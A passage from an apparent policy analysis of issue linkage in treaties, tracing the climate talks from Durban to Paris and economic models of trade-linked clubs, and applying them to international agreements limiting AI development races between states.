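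By 2020, a year of pandemic shutdowns, the EU's emissions were roughly 30 percent below 1990 levels anyway. Recession, cheaper renewable energy and the EU's own laws had produced much of the cut it had offered to trade. A government has little reason to make concessions in return for a cut it expects a rival to make regardless.

### The Durban bargain

The EU had more leverage at the Durban conference in late 2011 than at Copenhagen two years earlier. Kyoto's limits had one year left to run, and the EU was the only large economy still willing to renew its own. Japan had declared at the previous conference, in Cancún, that it would not accept a second Kyoto target under any conditions, and Canada and Russia had taken similar positions. Developing countries strongly wanted the limits renewed, because Kyoto was the only treaty that placed binding limits on rich states and none on them. A representative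 of the southern African states called Kyoto the only suitable tool for keeping the world committed to cutting emissions.

The EU said it would accept a second Kyoto period if all governments agreed to start negotiating a new treaty that covered every major emitter. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 November* (2011) credits this "roadmap" with shaping the conference. In its earlier offer, the EU had asked others to promise cuts, but now it asked them only to open talks. This time the EU could also withhold something that mattered more to the states it was trying to persuade, and that would lapse on a known date.

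The EU also split the opposition. The small island states and the least developed countries joined it in a public statement of support, which put China and India in the position of blocking the states most exposed to climate change. This was not enough to win their agreement, so the EU had to reassure both governments that they would only need to turn their existing pledges into a new legal arrangement. It also accepted that the new treaty would apply from 2020, which angered its island allies, who wanted action sooner.

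The last dispute was about legal form. The draft allowed the talks to end in a "legal outcome". The EU and Colombia thought this option too weak, but India refused to drop it. More than a day after the conference should have ended, the president told the delegates to settle the dispute in a huddle on the floor. They came back with "agreed outcome with legal force", which the EU and India could both support, probably because each could read it differently. The Bulletin warned at the time that other countries might use the phrase as an "escape hatch" from a new protocol.

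The conference then adopted four decisions as a package, covering the second Kyoto period, the talks on a treaty "applicable to all Parties", the remaining work of the convention track, and the Green Climate Fund, through which rich states would help pay for action in poorer ones. Raman, in *Major clash of paradigms in launch of new climate talks*, a critical account for the Third World Network, complains that delegates received the package on a take-it-or-leave-it basis after many ministers had gone home. Venezuela's delegate said she had received threats that there would be no second Kyoto period and no fund if her country rejected one of the texts. Paraguay had asked for a second Kyoto period without conditions. These complaints are decent evidence that the decisions really were linked, because nobody would need to threaten a country whose consent did not matter.

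Neither side gave up much. The EU's own laws already required a 20 percent cut by 2020, so a second Kyoto period put that cut into international legal form but added little to it. In exchange, the others agreed to a mandate to negotiate, with a deadline of 2015. Parties left the exact Kyoto targets and the length of the second period for the following year, and C2ES's *COP17 Summary* (2011) notes that they did the same with the question of when and how anyone would pay into the fund.

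The American delegation supported the package. Treating all parties alike removed Kyoto's exemption for developing countries, which the Senate had rejected in 1997. One American negotiator said that selling a treaty at home had just gone from impossible to very hard. C2ES's *COP 17 Durban* (2011) describes the result as keeping Kyoto alive on a "limited, transitional basis" while pointing towards a pact that would treat parties more equally.

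### Who left the stricter track

The Durban bargain did not keep the states that were already leaving Kyoto. IISD (2011), which publishes the Bulletin, reported that 35 industrialised countries had agreed to the second commitment period. The day after the conference, Canada announced that it would withdraw from the protocol altogether. Its emissions were far above its limit, and its government argued that a treaty without limits for the United States and China could not work. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, just before the first period ended, so Canada faced no penalty for missing its target.

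That same month, a conference in Doha adopted the Doha Amendment, which set targets for the second period, 2013 to 2020. The targets covered the EU, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and a number of smaller or formerly Soviet economies, which together produced roughly 15 percent of the world's emissions. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol without new targets. New Zealand made its pledge under the parent convention instead, which was what developing countries had feared in Bali.

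| State | Kyoto target for 2008–2012 | Kyoto target for 2013–2020 | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | Party |
| Australia | Yes, after ratifying in 2007 | Yes | Party |
| Canada | Yes, but withdrew in 2012 | No | Party |
| Japan | Yes | No | Party |
| Russia | Yes | No | Party since 2019 |
| China and India | Exempt | Exempt | Parties |
| United States | Never ratified | No | Joined 2016, left 2020, rejoined 2021, left 2026 |

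The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of Kyoto's parties, or 144 states. It took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered, so for eight years the EU's half of the Durban bargain had political but not legal force. No state had a veto this time, but most of the 144 were developing countries with no target of their own and little reason to hurry. The states with targets mostly applied them without waiting for the amendment to take effect. The EU did not deposit its acceptance until December 2017, two years after obtaining the treaty it wanted in exchange. That delay was probably due more to slow procedures in its member states than to strategy.

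Russia's ratification in 2004 was valuable to the EU because the Kyoto Protocol could not take effect without it. A second Russian emissions target would not have brought any agreement into force, so the EU had no comparable reason to offer anything in return, and Russia did not propose such a target.

### Paris

The talks launched in Durban ended on schedule in Paris in December 2015. Two years earlier, in Warsaw, governments had settled the central design question by inviting every state to prepare an "intended nationally determined contribution", a plan of its own choosing. The Paris Agreement obliges each party to prepare such a plan, report on it and submit a new one every five years, but not to achieve the plan's target. A committee reviews compliance but cannot punish anyone.

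The final draft of the Paris Agreement said that developed countries "shall" undertake economy-wide emission targets. The American delegation insisted on "should", and the French presidency made the change as a technical correction. President Obama could then join by executive action, without a Senate vote. The Senate's 1997 resolution had opposed treaties that would "mandate new commitments to limit or reduce" emissions while leaving developing countries out. The Paris Agreement sidestepped that condition because it did not fix the size of any country's emission cuts.

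The Paris Agreement's threshold for taking effect was easier to meet than Kyoto's. It required 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of global emissions. China accounted for about 20 percent on the official list and the United States for about 18 percent, so no single state could block the treaty as Russia had been able to block Kyoto. The agreement took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption, compared with more than seven years for Kyoto.

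### Why they joined

The case for linkage rests mainly on the Durban conference. Governments had no mandate to negotiate a treaty that applied to everyone until they agreed on one there, with a deadline. India resisted the wording until the last hour, which suggests that it would not have accepted the mandate on its own. It accepted the mandate as part of a package that included things developing countries wanted. Without the EU's offer, the talks might well have continued on two separate tracks past 2012.

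But the link only opened a negotiation, and the agreement that states eventually joined was far weaker than the one the EU had sought. Obligations weakened at nearly every step that brought reluctant states closer to joining. In Bali the United States accepted "commitments or actions". In Copenhagen China and India made pledges of their own choosing, two years before the Durban bargain. In Paris the targets were no longer legally binding.

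Canada, Japan and Russia offer the best test because, during the same years, they refused binding targets in the Kyoto track and made voluntary pledges in the other. If linkage had been strong enough to bring states under binding limits, it should at least have kept the states already bound by them. The comparison is imperfect because the tracks differed in membership as well as in legal form. Japan's main complaint was that Kyoto left out the United States and China, and it might have accepted a binding target in a treaty that included both. No government proposed such a treaty in a form that either the United States or China would sign, so this was never tested.

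A rival explanation is that the two largest emitters deserve the credit. On 12 November 2014, Presidents Obama and Xi announced their climate plans together in Beijing. The United States would cut emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. This addressed the complaint behind the Senate's resolution, that American industry would carry a burden that Chinese industry did not. Negotiators later adopted the announcement's formula on the differing responsibilities of rich and poor states almost word for word. The two governments ratified the Paris Agreement together in September 2016.

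The announcement came too late to explain the Paris Agreement's basic design, though. Governments had already agreed on a treaty for all countries in 2011 and on self-chosen contributions in 2013. Both powers had also made public pledges in 2009 without any joint announcement. Neither plan was formally conditional on the other. The understanding probably made the agreement more credible and its adoption more certain, and it may explain why the agreement took effect so fast.

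States joined mainly because the agreements dropped binding limits. The Durban link produced a single negotiation with a deadline, which was a real but smaller achievement. Money also mattered, at least for poorer states, although it is unclear from the record how many of them would have stayed away without the fund. Nobody in these talks tried to form a club like the one the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals created, so the climate case offers no evidence of what a stricter link would have achieved.

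Even the weaker terms did not keep the United States in. It left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 under President Biden, and left again on 27 January 2026, a year after President Trump's second administration gave notice. That month Trump also ordered withdrawal from the parent convention, which takes effect one year after formal notice. Governments had opened the Bali negotiating track under that convention largely to bring the United States back. American presidents were able to join and leave the Paris Agreement without the Senate. Leaving carries no penalty, and no other party's duties under the agreement depend on American membership.

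## When does a link give a refuser a reason to join?

The climate talks never tested a link that denied outsiders something valuable. Economists have worked out in theory when such a link should succeed, and an example with two states illustrates most of their argument.

State A restrains its AI work regardless of what state B does, and B doesn't restrain its own. By joining A's agreement, B would lose 3 units of value and gain 1 unit from extra safety. That is a net loss of 2, so B stays out. A then makes a trade deal worth 5 units to B conditional on joining. B now gets 3 if it joins (1 − 3 + 5) and 0 if it refuses, so it joins. This works as long as the trade deal is worth more to B than the 2 units it loses by accepting the limit, even if B's view of AI doesn't change.

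This works only if B cannot gain more outside the agreement. If B expects to gain 6 by racing on, it stays out, because joining would gain it only 3. The trade deal would have to be worth more than 8 for B to join. The link then does harm, because the two states lose their trade and B keeps racing.

A must also be willing to carry out its threat. Suppose that trade with B is worth 2 to A. Once B has refused, A would lose 2 by shutting it out and would not reverse the refusal, so A would do better to trade anyway. If B anticipates this, it expects 3 from joining and 5 from staying out, so the threat gives it no reason to join.

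| Situation | B gets by joining | B gets by staying out | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade at stake | −2 | 0 | Stays out |
| Trade depends on joining | 3 | 0 | Joins |
| Trade depends on joining, but racing on is worth 6 | 3 | 6 | Stays out |
| B expects A to trade with it anyway | 3 | 5 | Stays out |

### Why treaties without a link stay small or shallow

With more than two states, the value of joining also depends on how many others have joined. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, set out the usual two-part test. An agreement is profitable if every member does at least as well as it would if nobody cooperated. It is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Many treaties would be profitable but not stable, because outsiders also benefit from them.

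In Carraro and Siniscalco's model, each state decides alone whether to join, and the members then decide together what to do. In the earlier ten-state example, a state that keeps the limit loses 5 and makes all ten states safer by 1. A state that leaves a group of ten gets 9 instead of 5, because the other nine still find the limit worth keeping. Groups of nine, eight and seven lose members for the same reason.

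A group of six states is stable. Each member gains 1, and if one left, the remaining five would only break even by keeping the limit. If they then dropped it, the state that left would get nothing, so each member has reason to stay. Each of the four outsiders gets 6 and would get only 2 by joining. Together, the ten states gain 30 out of a possible 50.

More states join when the limit costs more to keep, but they then have less to gain from the treaty. If keeping the limit costs each state 9, all ten join, but each gains only 1. If it costs 2, only three join, and the ten states together gain 24 out of a possible 80.

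Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, came to the similarly discouraging conclusion that when many countries share a resource and no outside authority can enforce the treaty, an agreement does little better than no cooperation. He used two models, one of them an infinitely repeated game. That result is less worrying for a cap on the largest training runs, which few states could exceed, than for rules on how people use AI, which almost any state could ignore.

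Negotiators can try to deter states from leaving by making the whole treaty lapse if any state does. Carraro and Siniscalco mention the Maastricht treaty as an agreement that required unanimity. But if one of ten states left, the other nine would still be better off with the limit than without it, so they would be tempted to renew it among themselves.

European governments have tried a milder version of this threat, offering to do more if others did the same. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes two such offers that preceded the EU's 30 percent pledge. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries adopted one, and in 1997 European officials offered a 15 percent emissions cut on similar terms. The other countries refused both times. Europe dropped the tax and settled for an 8 percent cut.

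Barrett also argues that solving one part of the problem tends to shift it to another. A treaty needs broad participation, compliance and substantial cuts at the same time. When the United States rejected Kyoto, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their forests in return for ratifying. Granting it preserved participation but reduced the cuts. Penalties can have the same effect, because governments that expect to face them will negotiate for terms they can easily meet.

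### Tying the limit to a benefit that members can withhold

A link can change these incentives if it adds a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders. *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1995) finds that an environmental agreement that is profitable but unstable becomes stable when states tie it to cooperation on research. Every state benefits from cleaner air, but members can keep much of their joint research to themselves, so a state that abandons the environmental limit also loses the research. *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions* (Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan, 2000) likewise finds that a country has less reason to free-ride if it then loses access to foreign technology that it wants.

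The benefit must be available only to members. If B can copy the research or buy the same goods elsewhere, it loses less by staying out. In the two-state example, a rival bloc could keep B out by offering it trade worth 4, because B gets only 3 by joining. Rival blocs are possible in theory. Carraro and Siniscalco report that when states can form several agreements, models of climate talks never end with one agreement that includes everybody. With fifteen identical countries, one solution is a group of nine and a group of six.

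A club's appeal to refusers depends on who is already in it. Scholefield and colleagues expect that restricting trade in AI products with states that fail certification could be a powerful incentive to sign if the leading AI states, such as the United States and China, adopted the restrictions. This incentive doesn't help much when one of those two is the refuser.

Members may also turn applicants away to protect their exclusive benefit. In Carraro and Siniscalco's later paper, joint research lets members produce more cheaply than outsiders. Each new member reduces this advantage and adds less to the research than the last, so beyond a certain size the members prefer to admit no one else. Some states then stay out by choice, while others are willing to join but cannot. An AI club that shared its best chips or models would be prone to exclude applicants too, since its members would probably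 value their lead over B. If B suspects that they will never let it in, it has no reason to accept the limit.

*Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2003) examines whether governments would choose to link two negotiations if they voted on it before the talks began. State A's choice shows why they might vote against a link. Suppose B's restraint is worth 4 to A, on top of the 2 A gets from trade. Without a link, A gets 2 and B races. With a link that A enforces, A gets 6 if B joins and nothing if B refuses. A should link the talks only if it thinks B has more than a one in three chance of joining.

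### Paying with a concession

A link can compensate a refuser for joining, as well as take away trade that both sides already enjoy. In *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979), the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett treated linkage as a substitute for cash. Some agreements would produce a gain overall but leave one side worse off. The winner could pay the loser, but governments find such payments hard to defend at home. A second agreement that favours the loser can compensate it instead.

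B's restraint makes A 4 better off and B 2 worse off, for a joint gain of 2. A could pay B 3 in cash, which would leave each of them 1 better off, but few legislatures would vote to pay a rival for not building AI. A might instead open a protected market to B, losing 1 itself while B gains 5. Each side would then be 3 better off than with no deal.

This version makes A's threat much more believable. Opening the market has drawbacks for A, so A is glad to keep it closed if B refuses the limit. The weak point is now A's promise, because A would still rather keep the market closed after B has restrained itself. B can protect itself by restraining its AI work in stages and resuming it if the market stays closed. That only works if B can reverse the halt and doesn't fall far behind in the meantime.

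Sebenius cautions that adding an issue can also eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. If A lost 5 instead of 1 by opening the market, the package would leave A 1 worse off. The people who decide on trade also rarely worry about AI. A farm lobby with no opinion on training runs could block the whole package.

### Making the threat of exclusion credible

Carraro and Siniscalco doubt that a country can credibly threaten to harm its own environment, and point out that countries which benefit from an agreement may still lose by imposing economic sanctions to support it. Barrett gives an example from the Kyoto Protocol, which allowed its parties to bar a non-compliant state from trading emission permits. Barring a large seller would raise the price for every state buying permits, while barring a large buyer would lower it for every state selling them. Either way, some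 of the states meant to punish the offender would lose money.

Mild punishments tend to be more credible than severe ones, and a mild one would be enough here because B loses only 2 by accepting the limit. If A withheld half of the 5 units of trade, B would get 2.5 by staying out, less than the 3 it would get by joining. A would lose 1 instead of 2 by imposing the sanction, assuming that its losses fall in proportion. This would make the threat more credible, but A would still have to be willing to take that loss.

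A treaty or a domestic law could make exclusion automatic by forbidding trade with states that have not accepted the limit, so that no minister has to choose to lose 2 after B refuses. Governments can repeal laws, so the commitment holds only if A would lose more from repeal than from the sanction, for instance because other parties to the treaty would retaliate. If A has misjudged B, and racing on is worth 6 to B, the commitment leaves A with a sanction that achieves nothing.

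A state can also gain from excluding a refuser. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties was credible because it kept production from moving to them. In the AI example, B's unrestricted companies might take business worth 3 from A's restricted ones. If A shut them out of its market, it would lose 2 in trade but keep the 3 in business, so it would have reason to carry out the threat. This favours withholding access to the market for AI services, since a ban on B's fish would not stop AI business from moving to B. But the more A gains by keeping B out, the less it wants B to join, which brings back the problem of the club that prefers to stay small.

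A may also carry out the threat to protect its later bargains. Suppose it expects to negotiate with states C, D and E, and a reputation for keeping its word is worth 1 to it in each of those talks. Carrying out the threat then makes sense, because A loses 2 now but gains 3 later. This reasoning fits a long series of negotiations with middling states better than a standoff with one superpower, because if B is the only refuser that matters, A has few later bargains to protect.

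### Pooling the penalties for cheating

B might also join, accept the trade deal and then train forbidden models in secret. Economic research on companies suggests that a link could help here too. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, 1990) shows that firms that meet in several markets can find it easier to keep prices high if a firm that undercuts its rivals in one market faces retaliation in all of them. The threat of retaliation in a market where cheating is clearly unprofitable can then deter cheating in one where it is tempting.

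Suppose cheating on the AI limit would gain B 5 and lose it 3 in future cooperation on AI, so B would cheat. Cheating on trade would gain it 2 and lose it 6, so it keeps the trade deal. The two governments then link the agreements, so that a breach of either ends both. If B cheats at all, it does best to cheat on both, since it would lose both agreements anyway. That would gain it 7 but lose it 9, so B keeps both agreements.

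B would lose 4 more than it gained by cheating on the trade deal, but 2 less than it gained by breaking the AI limit. If cheating on trade made B lose only 3, the margin protecting the trade deal would fall to 1. Without a link, the trade deal would survive, since B would lose 3 to gain 2. With the link, B would gain 7 by breaking both agreements and lose only 6, so the link would put a working trade deal at risk without saving the AI limit. Governments should therefore be wary of tying AI limits to an agreement that barely deters cheating.

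Bernheim and Whinston also found conditions under which linking changes nothing. If the firms and markets are identical, for example, cheating is equally tempting in every market, and no market has spare deterrence that could prevent cheating in another. Giancarlo Spagnolo's *On Interdependent Supergames* (1999) finds more benefit from linking when each additional loss hurts a firm more than the last. Losing two markets at once is then worse than the sum of the two separate losses, so the threat is stronger. Governments may well feel the same way about losing trade and security together.

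In *Trade policy, cross-border externalities and lobbies* (2005), Nuno Limão found that linking two issues in a trade treaty strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other if a government values them independently. Cooperation on both can improve if progress on one makes progress on the other more attractive. A deal that lets a state import advanced chips and requires monitoring of how it uses them might meet this condition, because monitoring makes the sale safer for the exporter.

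Barrett is sceptical of enforcing many different limits through one system. In his view, Kyoto's single basket of greenhouse gases made enforcement depend on the gases whose limits were hardest to enforce, and separate agreements on some industrial gases could have achieved more. He would keep the agreements linked but enforce each in the way that suits it best. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, which favours pooling only when the strong agreement's enforcement is enough to sustain the weak one as well.

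This works only if other states notice the breach and the cheater cares about what happens afterwards. In a race, the cheater may not care. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between AI developers who can follow safety precautions or skip them to go faster. Adding developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move did not improve safety. This strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but here a developer that ignored safety could still take the main prize. Outcomes were better when safe developers could slow down reckless ones during the race, even if doing so also slowed the safe developers. By analogy, a sanction that cuts off chips immediately should deter more than one that damages B's exports over ten years.

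### When a leading state would enter a treaty

So far B's gain from racing has been fixed at 6, but in reality it depends on how likely B is to win and how dangerous the race is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop their technology while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies, in which each company considers only the current state of play. When the risk is high, the leading company holds back out of self-interest. In between, both outcomes are possible, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United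 States and China.

If so, a link is most necessary when states see little danger, since nothing else will restrain them. When they see moderate danger, a smaller inducement might be enough to bring them to restraint. Restraint is also harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities, because a cheater can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put numbers on a state's decision to enter a treaty. Their report is about chips with a built-in processor that could prove to other countries how the chips are used. An appendix models two rival states or blocs, each of which can cooperate or race. It has four variables:

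- U(C), the value of mutual cooperation, which they set at 1
- U(W), the value of winning the race, relative to cooperation
- P(doom), the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides
- P(W|D), the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect

They assume that cooperation preserves the balance of power and avoids the major risks. Once one side detects cheating, it abandons the agreement too. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A state therefore prefers the treaty as long as

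U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The main example assumes that winning is worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. The 10 percent is based partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. It is higher than the survey figure because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous and because it also covers lesser disasters. With these values, a state keeps to the treaty unless its chance of winning by defecting first exceeds about 74 percent.

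They treat entering a treaty as the same choice made from unequal starting points. They write that, given plausible values, joining may still suit a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning. It doesn't with the values in their example, where winning is worth 1.5, the treaty is worth 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90 percent. Staying out is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, slightly more than the treaty. This leader would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above one in six, or above 37.5 percent if it valued winning at 2.

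As Aarne and Petrie suggest, the laggard can make up the difference by offering concessions that make the treaty worth more to the leader. In the 80 percent case, the concessions would need to add just over 0.08. The laggard could give up much more than that and still prefer the treaty, since it expects 1 from the treaty and only 0.27 from racing (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2). But 0.08 is 8 percent of the value the leader places on the whole existing balance of power, and the laggard must have something the leader values that much.

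The result depends on how states rank bad outcomes. Aarne and Petrie admit that governments would probably rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed by AI. If losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the leader's expected value from racing rises to about 1.13, and the laggard has to offer more to get the leader to join. If losing stays at 0 and a catastrophe counts as −1, the expected value of racing falls to 0.98, and the leader joins without any concession.

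*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for catastrophe being worse than losing the race. Two of the preprint's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited until it is demonstrably safe. In the paper's model, two states each choose between pausing and racing with a 15 percent risk of disaster. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

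The state that needs persuading differs between the two models. In Roussel and colleagues' winner-takes-all case with the least uncertainty about the technology, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would match a rival's pause even if the harm from a catastrophe were only 0.04 times the value of a safe win. The laggard would match the leader's pause only if the harm were more than 3.1 times that value. In this model, the leader can pause and still expect to win safely later, whereas Aarne and Petrie's treaty takes the prize away from both sides. The laggard is therefore likely to refuse a limit that preserves the leader's advantage, and the leader is likely to refuse one that freezes the balance of power. Negotiators can't know which state the link has to persuade until they decide which kind of limit they want.

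## What do simulations, experiments and statistics show?

Researchers have measured the effects of linkage on climate policy and military alliances, but hardly at all on AI. Economists have fed data on trade and emissions into models of clubs that penalise outsiders, and have paid students to play simplified versions of the same bargain. A political scientist has compared real negotiations with and without a trade offer. Most results favour linkage, but they depend heavily on how much members lose by shutting an outsider out.

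### A tariff on everything outsiders sell

The best-known simulation, from *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), uses data on output, emissions and trade from around 2011. It divides the world into 15 regions, each of which decides whether to join a climate club. Members must charge at least an agreed price for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted within their borders. They also put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them.

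Nordhaus tried four carbon prices between $12.50 and $100 a tonne, each with eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 percent. For each of the 44 combinations, a computer started with one set of members, moved randomly chosen groups of regions in or out, and kept a change if every region that moved was better off. It stopped when it could find no group whose members would all gain by moving, or when it began repeating the same sets of members, as it did for six combinations.

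In Nordhaus's model of climate agreements, no region joined at any carbon price unless outsiders faced a tariff. He also started the model with the industrialised states that had Kyoto targets as members, again without a tariff, and the group broke up in every run.

With a tariff, the outcome depended on the carbon price the club required. At $12.50 or $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent brought in every region. At $50, a 5 percent tariff secured more than 90 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region, and with medium tariffs the world's average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, but the harm the tariff does to an outsider does not increase. Most regions therefore preferred to pay the tariff, and the few that joined could not impose much of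 a penalty.

Carbon-intensive economies were the hardest to recruit. Across all combinations with a tariff, the EU joined in 83 percent of cases, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and South Africa in 45 percent.

Nordhaus estimates what the United States would gain or lose by joining a club that already includes the other rich countries, assuming a $25 carbon price. Joining leaves it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if the club has no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off if the club has a 4 percent tariff. Only $15.6 billion of that $52.3 billion difference comes from avoiding foreign tariffs on American exports; the other $36.7 billion comes from the tariffs the United States levies on countries still outside. That second gain disappears once everyone has joined, so the example overstates the club's appeal to latecomers, although they also face tariffs from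 more members until they join.

In this model, carrying out the threat does not hurt the members. A large market can force foreign sellers to lower their prices, so a small tariff makes the importing country richer as long as nobody retaliates. Nordhaus assumes nobody does, because governments would first amend trade law to forbid retaliation. The model also covers only one period. *Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus 2021) acknowledges this limitation of early club models.

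Participation hardly changed when Nordhaus varied the assumed gains from tariffs by a factor of six, but the results at carbon prices of $50 and $100 changed considerably when he varied the cost of cutting emissions by a factor of three. The model is therefore most sensitive to the cost of complying with the limit. Engineers can estimate that cost for emissions, but nobody has a comparable estimate for a cap on AI training.

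Nordhaus also considered a tariff based on the carbon content of each import and found that it did little to attract members, because most emissions do not come from producing traded goods. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates. A tariff on AI services alone would have the same weakness against a state that trains models mainly for its own armed forces.

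### How much the founders matter

Clubs still work in a newer model that drops the ban on retaliation. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, divide the world into 19 economies and 18 industries, using data mainly from 2014. A group of founders commits to the club first, and the other countries then decide whether to join. Members charge outsiders whatever tariffs benefit the members most, and outsiders can impose tariffs in return.

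If the EU and the United States found the club, every other country joins at a carbon price of up to $53 a tonne, and global emissions fall by 18.6 percent. If China is also a founder, the price can rise to $89 and emissions fall by 28 percent, which is 68 percent of the cut that an ideal worldwide carbon price would achieve. A club founded by the EU alone achieves 33 percent of that ideal cut.

Every country joins in all three cases partly because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour set the carbon price at the highest level that every country would accept. Their results therefore show how much a club can demand. Even the EU alone can recruit the United States and China, but only to a fairly weak limit. This could give some encouragement to a middle power hoping to start an AI club. But the climate club is strong when the United States and China found it with the EU, and they are the two states whose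 refusal would matter most for AI. The model assumes that founders are willing to join.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour use the same model to test carbon border taxes, which charge imports for the emissions from making them, whether or not the exporting country has joined any agreement. In the model, these taxes close only 3.4 percent of the gap that free-riding leaves. The researchers conclude that trade policy works much better as a threat to governments than as an indirect tax on foreign factories.

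Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2025), in *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, found that the countries gaining most from trade agreements also produce more trade-related emissions. This is one reason trade suits climate policy, because threatening market access puts the most pressure on countries that produce more of these emissions. There is no similar reason to expect the states that depend most on trade to be the ones training the most powerful AI models.

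### A threat that would hurt those who made it

Shortly after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002), in *Back to Kyoto?*, simulated an attempt to bring the country back in. The EU, Japan and Russia would cooperate with the United States on research only if it met its Kyoto target. The model has six regions: these four, China and the rest of the world. Its key variable is how much more members learn from one another's research than outsiders do, and they tried six values between 0.1 and 1.5. They left out international trading in emission permits because trading would have reduced the need for new technology and made the offer less attractive.

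At 0.66 and above, the deal met the usual two conditions for a treaty. All four regions did better than under the existing arrangement, and none would have gained by leaving if that meant losing the shared research.

The next test was whether the other three would really exclude the United States if it refused. Over the period to 2050, there was no value at which all three preferred to exclude it. They stood to gain more from joint research than the United States did, and in the model that research was worth more to them than the extra climate protection, so they would have kept sharing research while the United States ignored its target. This is the same problem as in the two-state case, where A would lose by cutting off trade and B knows it.

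The exact figures are less reliable than the general finding. Over the shorter period to 2010, all three regions preferred exclusion at values of 0.20 and 0.66 but not at 0.33 or 1.00. Nothing about the bargain explains this pattern, so it may come from how the computer solved the model. The margins are also tiny. At 0.66, the full deal raises American consumption by less than 0.1 percent.

Buchner and colleagues then dropped the emission targets and let the four regions cooperate on research alone. Global emissions were 13 percent higher in 2010 and almost 50 percent higher in 2050 than with the EU, Japan and Russia under their Kyoto limits. Part of the increase came from removing the limits, but the research also increased economic growth by more than it reduced emissions per unit of output. An AI agreement that offered refusers chips or joint research would have a worse version of this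 problem, because the offer could directly speed up the AI development that the limit is meant to slow. A state that accepted the research and later broke the limit would be closer to the frontier of AI than if nobody had offered it anything.

### Paying people to play the game

When outsiders can retaliate, a state's best choice depends on how many others have joined. In a simple example, ten states can each join a treaty at a cost of 3 units. Free trade with each partner is worth 1 unit, members trade freely only with members, and outsiders trade freely only with outsiders. If eight others have joined, an outsider has one partner and would have eight by joining, so it would gain 7 units for a cost of 3. If only two others have joined, it would exchange seven partners for two and still bear the cost of 3. The tipping point is seven members, because each remaining state gains by joining once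 seven others have joined, and none gains before then. The same link can therefore lead to all ten states joining or none.

In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) studied whether people reach the better of these outcomes. Each player in their experiment could either keep a contribution and earn 5, or make it and earn 2 for every player, including themselves. Each group voted on whether to make cooperation on trade depend on contributing. Under one rule, a single vote imposed the link on everyone, while under the other, the link took effect only if a majority large enough to pass the tipping point voted for it.

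Players attempted the link more often when one vote was enough than under majority rule, but they were then less likely to coordinate on the good outcome. On balance, majority rule left players better off, especially when trade was worth little compared with the public good. Groups also did better when trade was worth more, which fits the theory, since valuable trade lowers the tipping point. If trade with each partner in the ten-state example were worth 3 units, six members would be enough to attract the rest.

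An AI treaty could apply the majority rule through its entry-into-force threshold, but a threshold based only on the number of states would not be enough. Thirty countries with small markets could meet it and still have little to withhold from the United States or China.

Barrett and Dannenberg also criticise Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders will not retaliate. Countries keep their tariffs low because they expect others to retaliate against any increase, so a promise to accept a tariff without retaliating is not believable. They add that his computer search doesn't show whether full membership is the only stable outcome or one of two. If there are two, a club could fail even where his model predicts success.

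In another experiment, penalties were costly for everyone involved. Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, recruited 315 students in Bologna to play 30 rounds in groups of three, with one small, one medium and one large player. Some groups played a version with a club, and others played versions without one. In each round, each player could keep 12 points, worth 36 euro cents, or contribute them. The large player's contribution gave each of the three players 8 points, the medium player's gave each 6 and the small player's gave each 4. If all three contributed, each earned 18 points, compared with 12 if none did.

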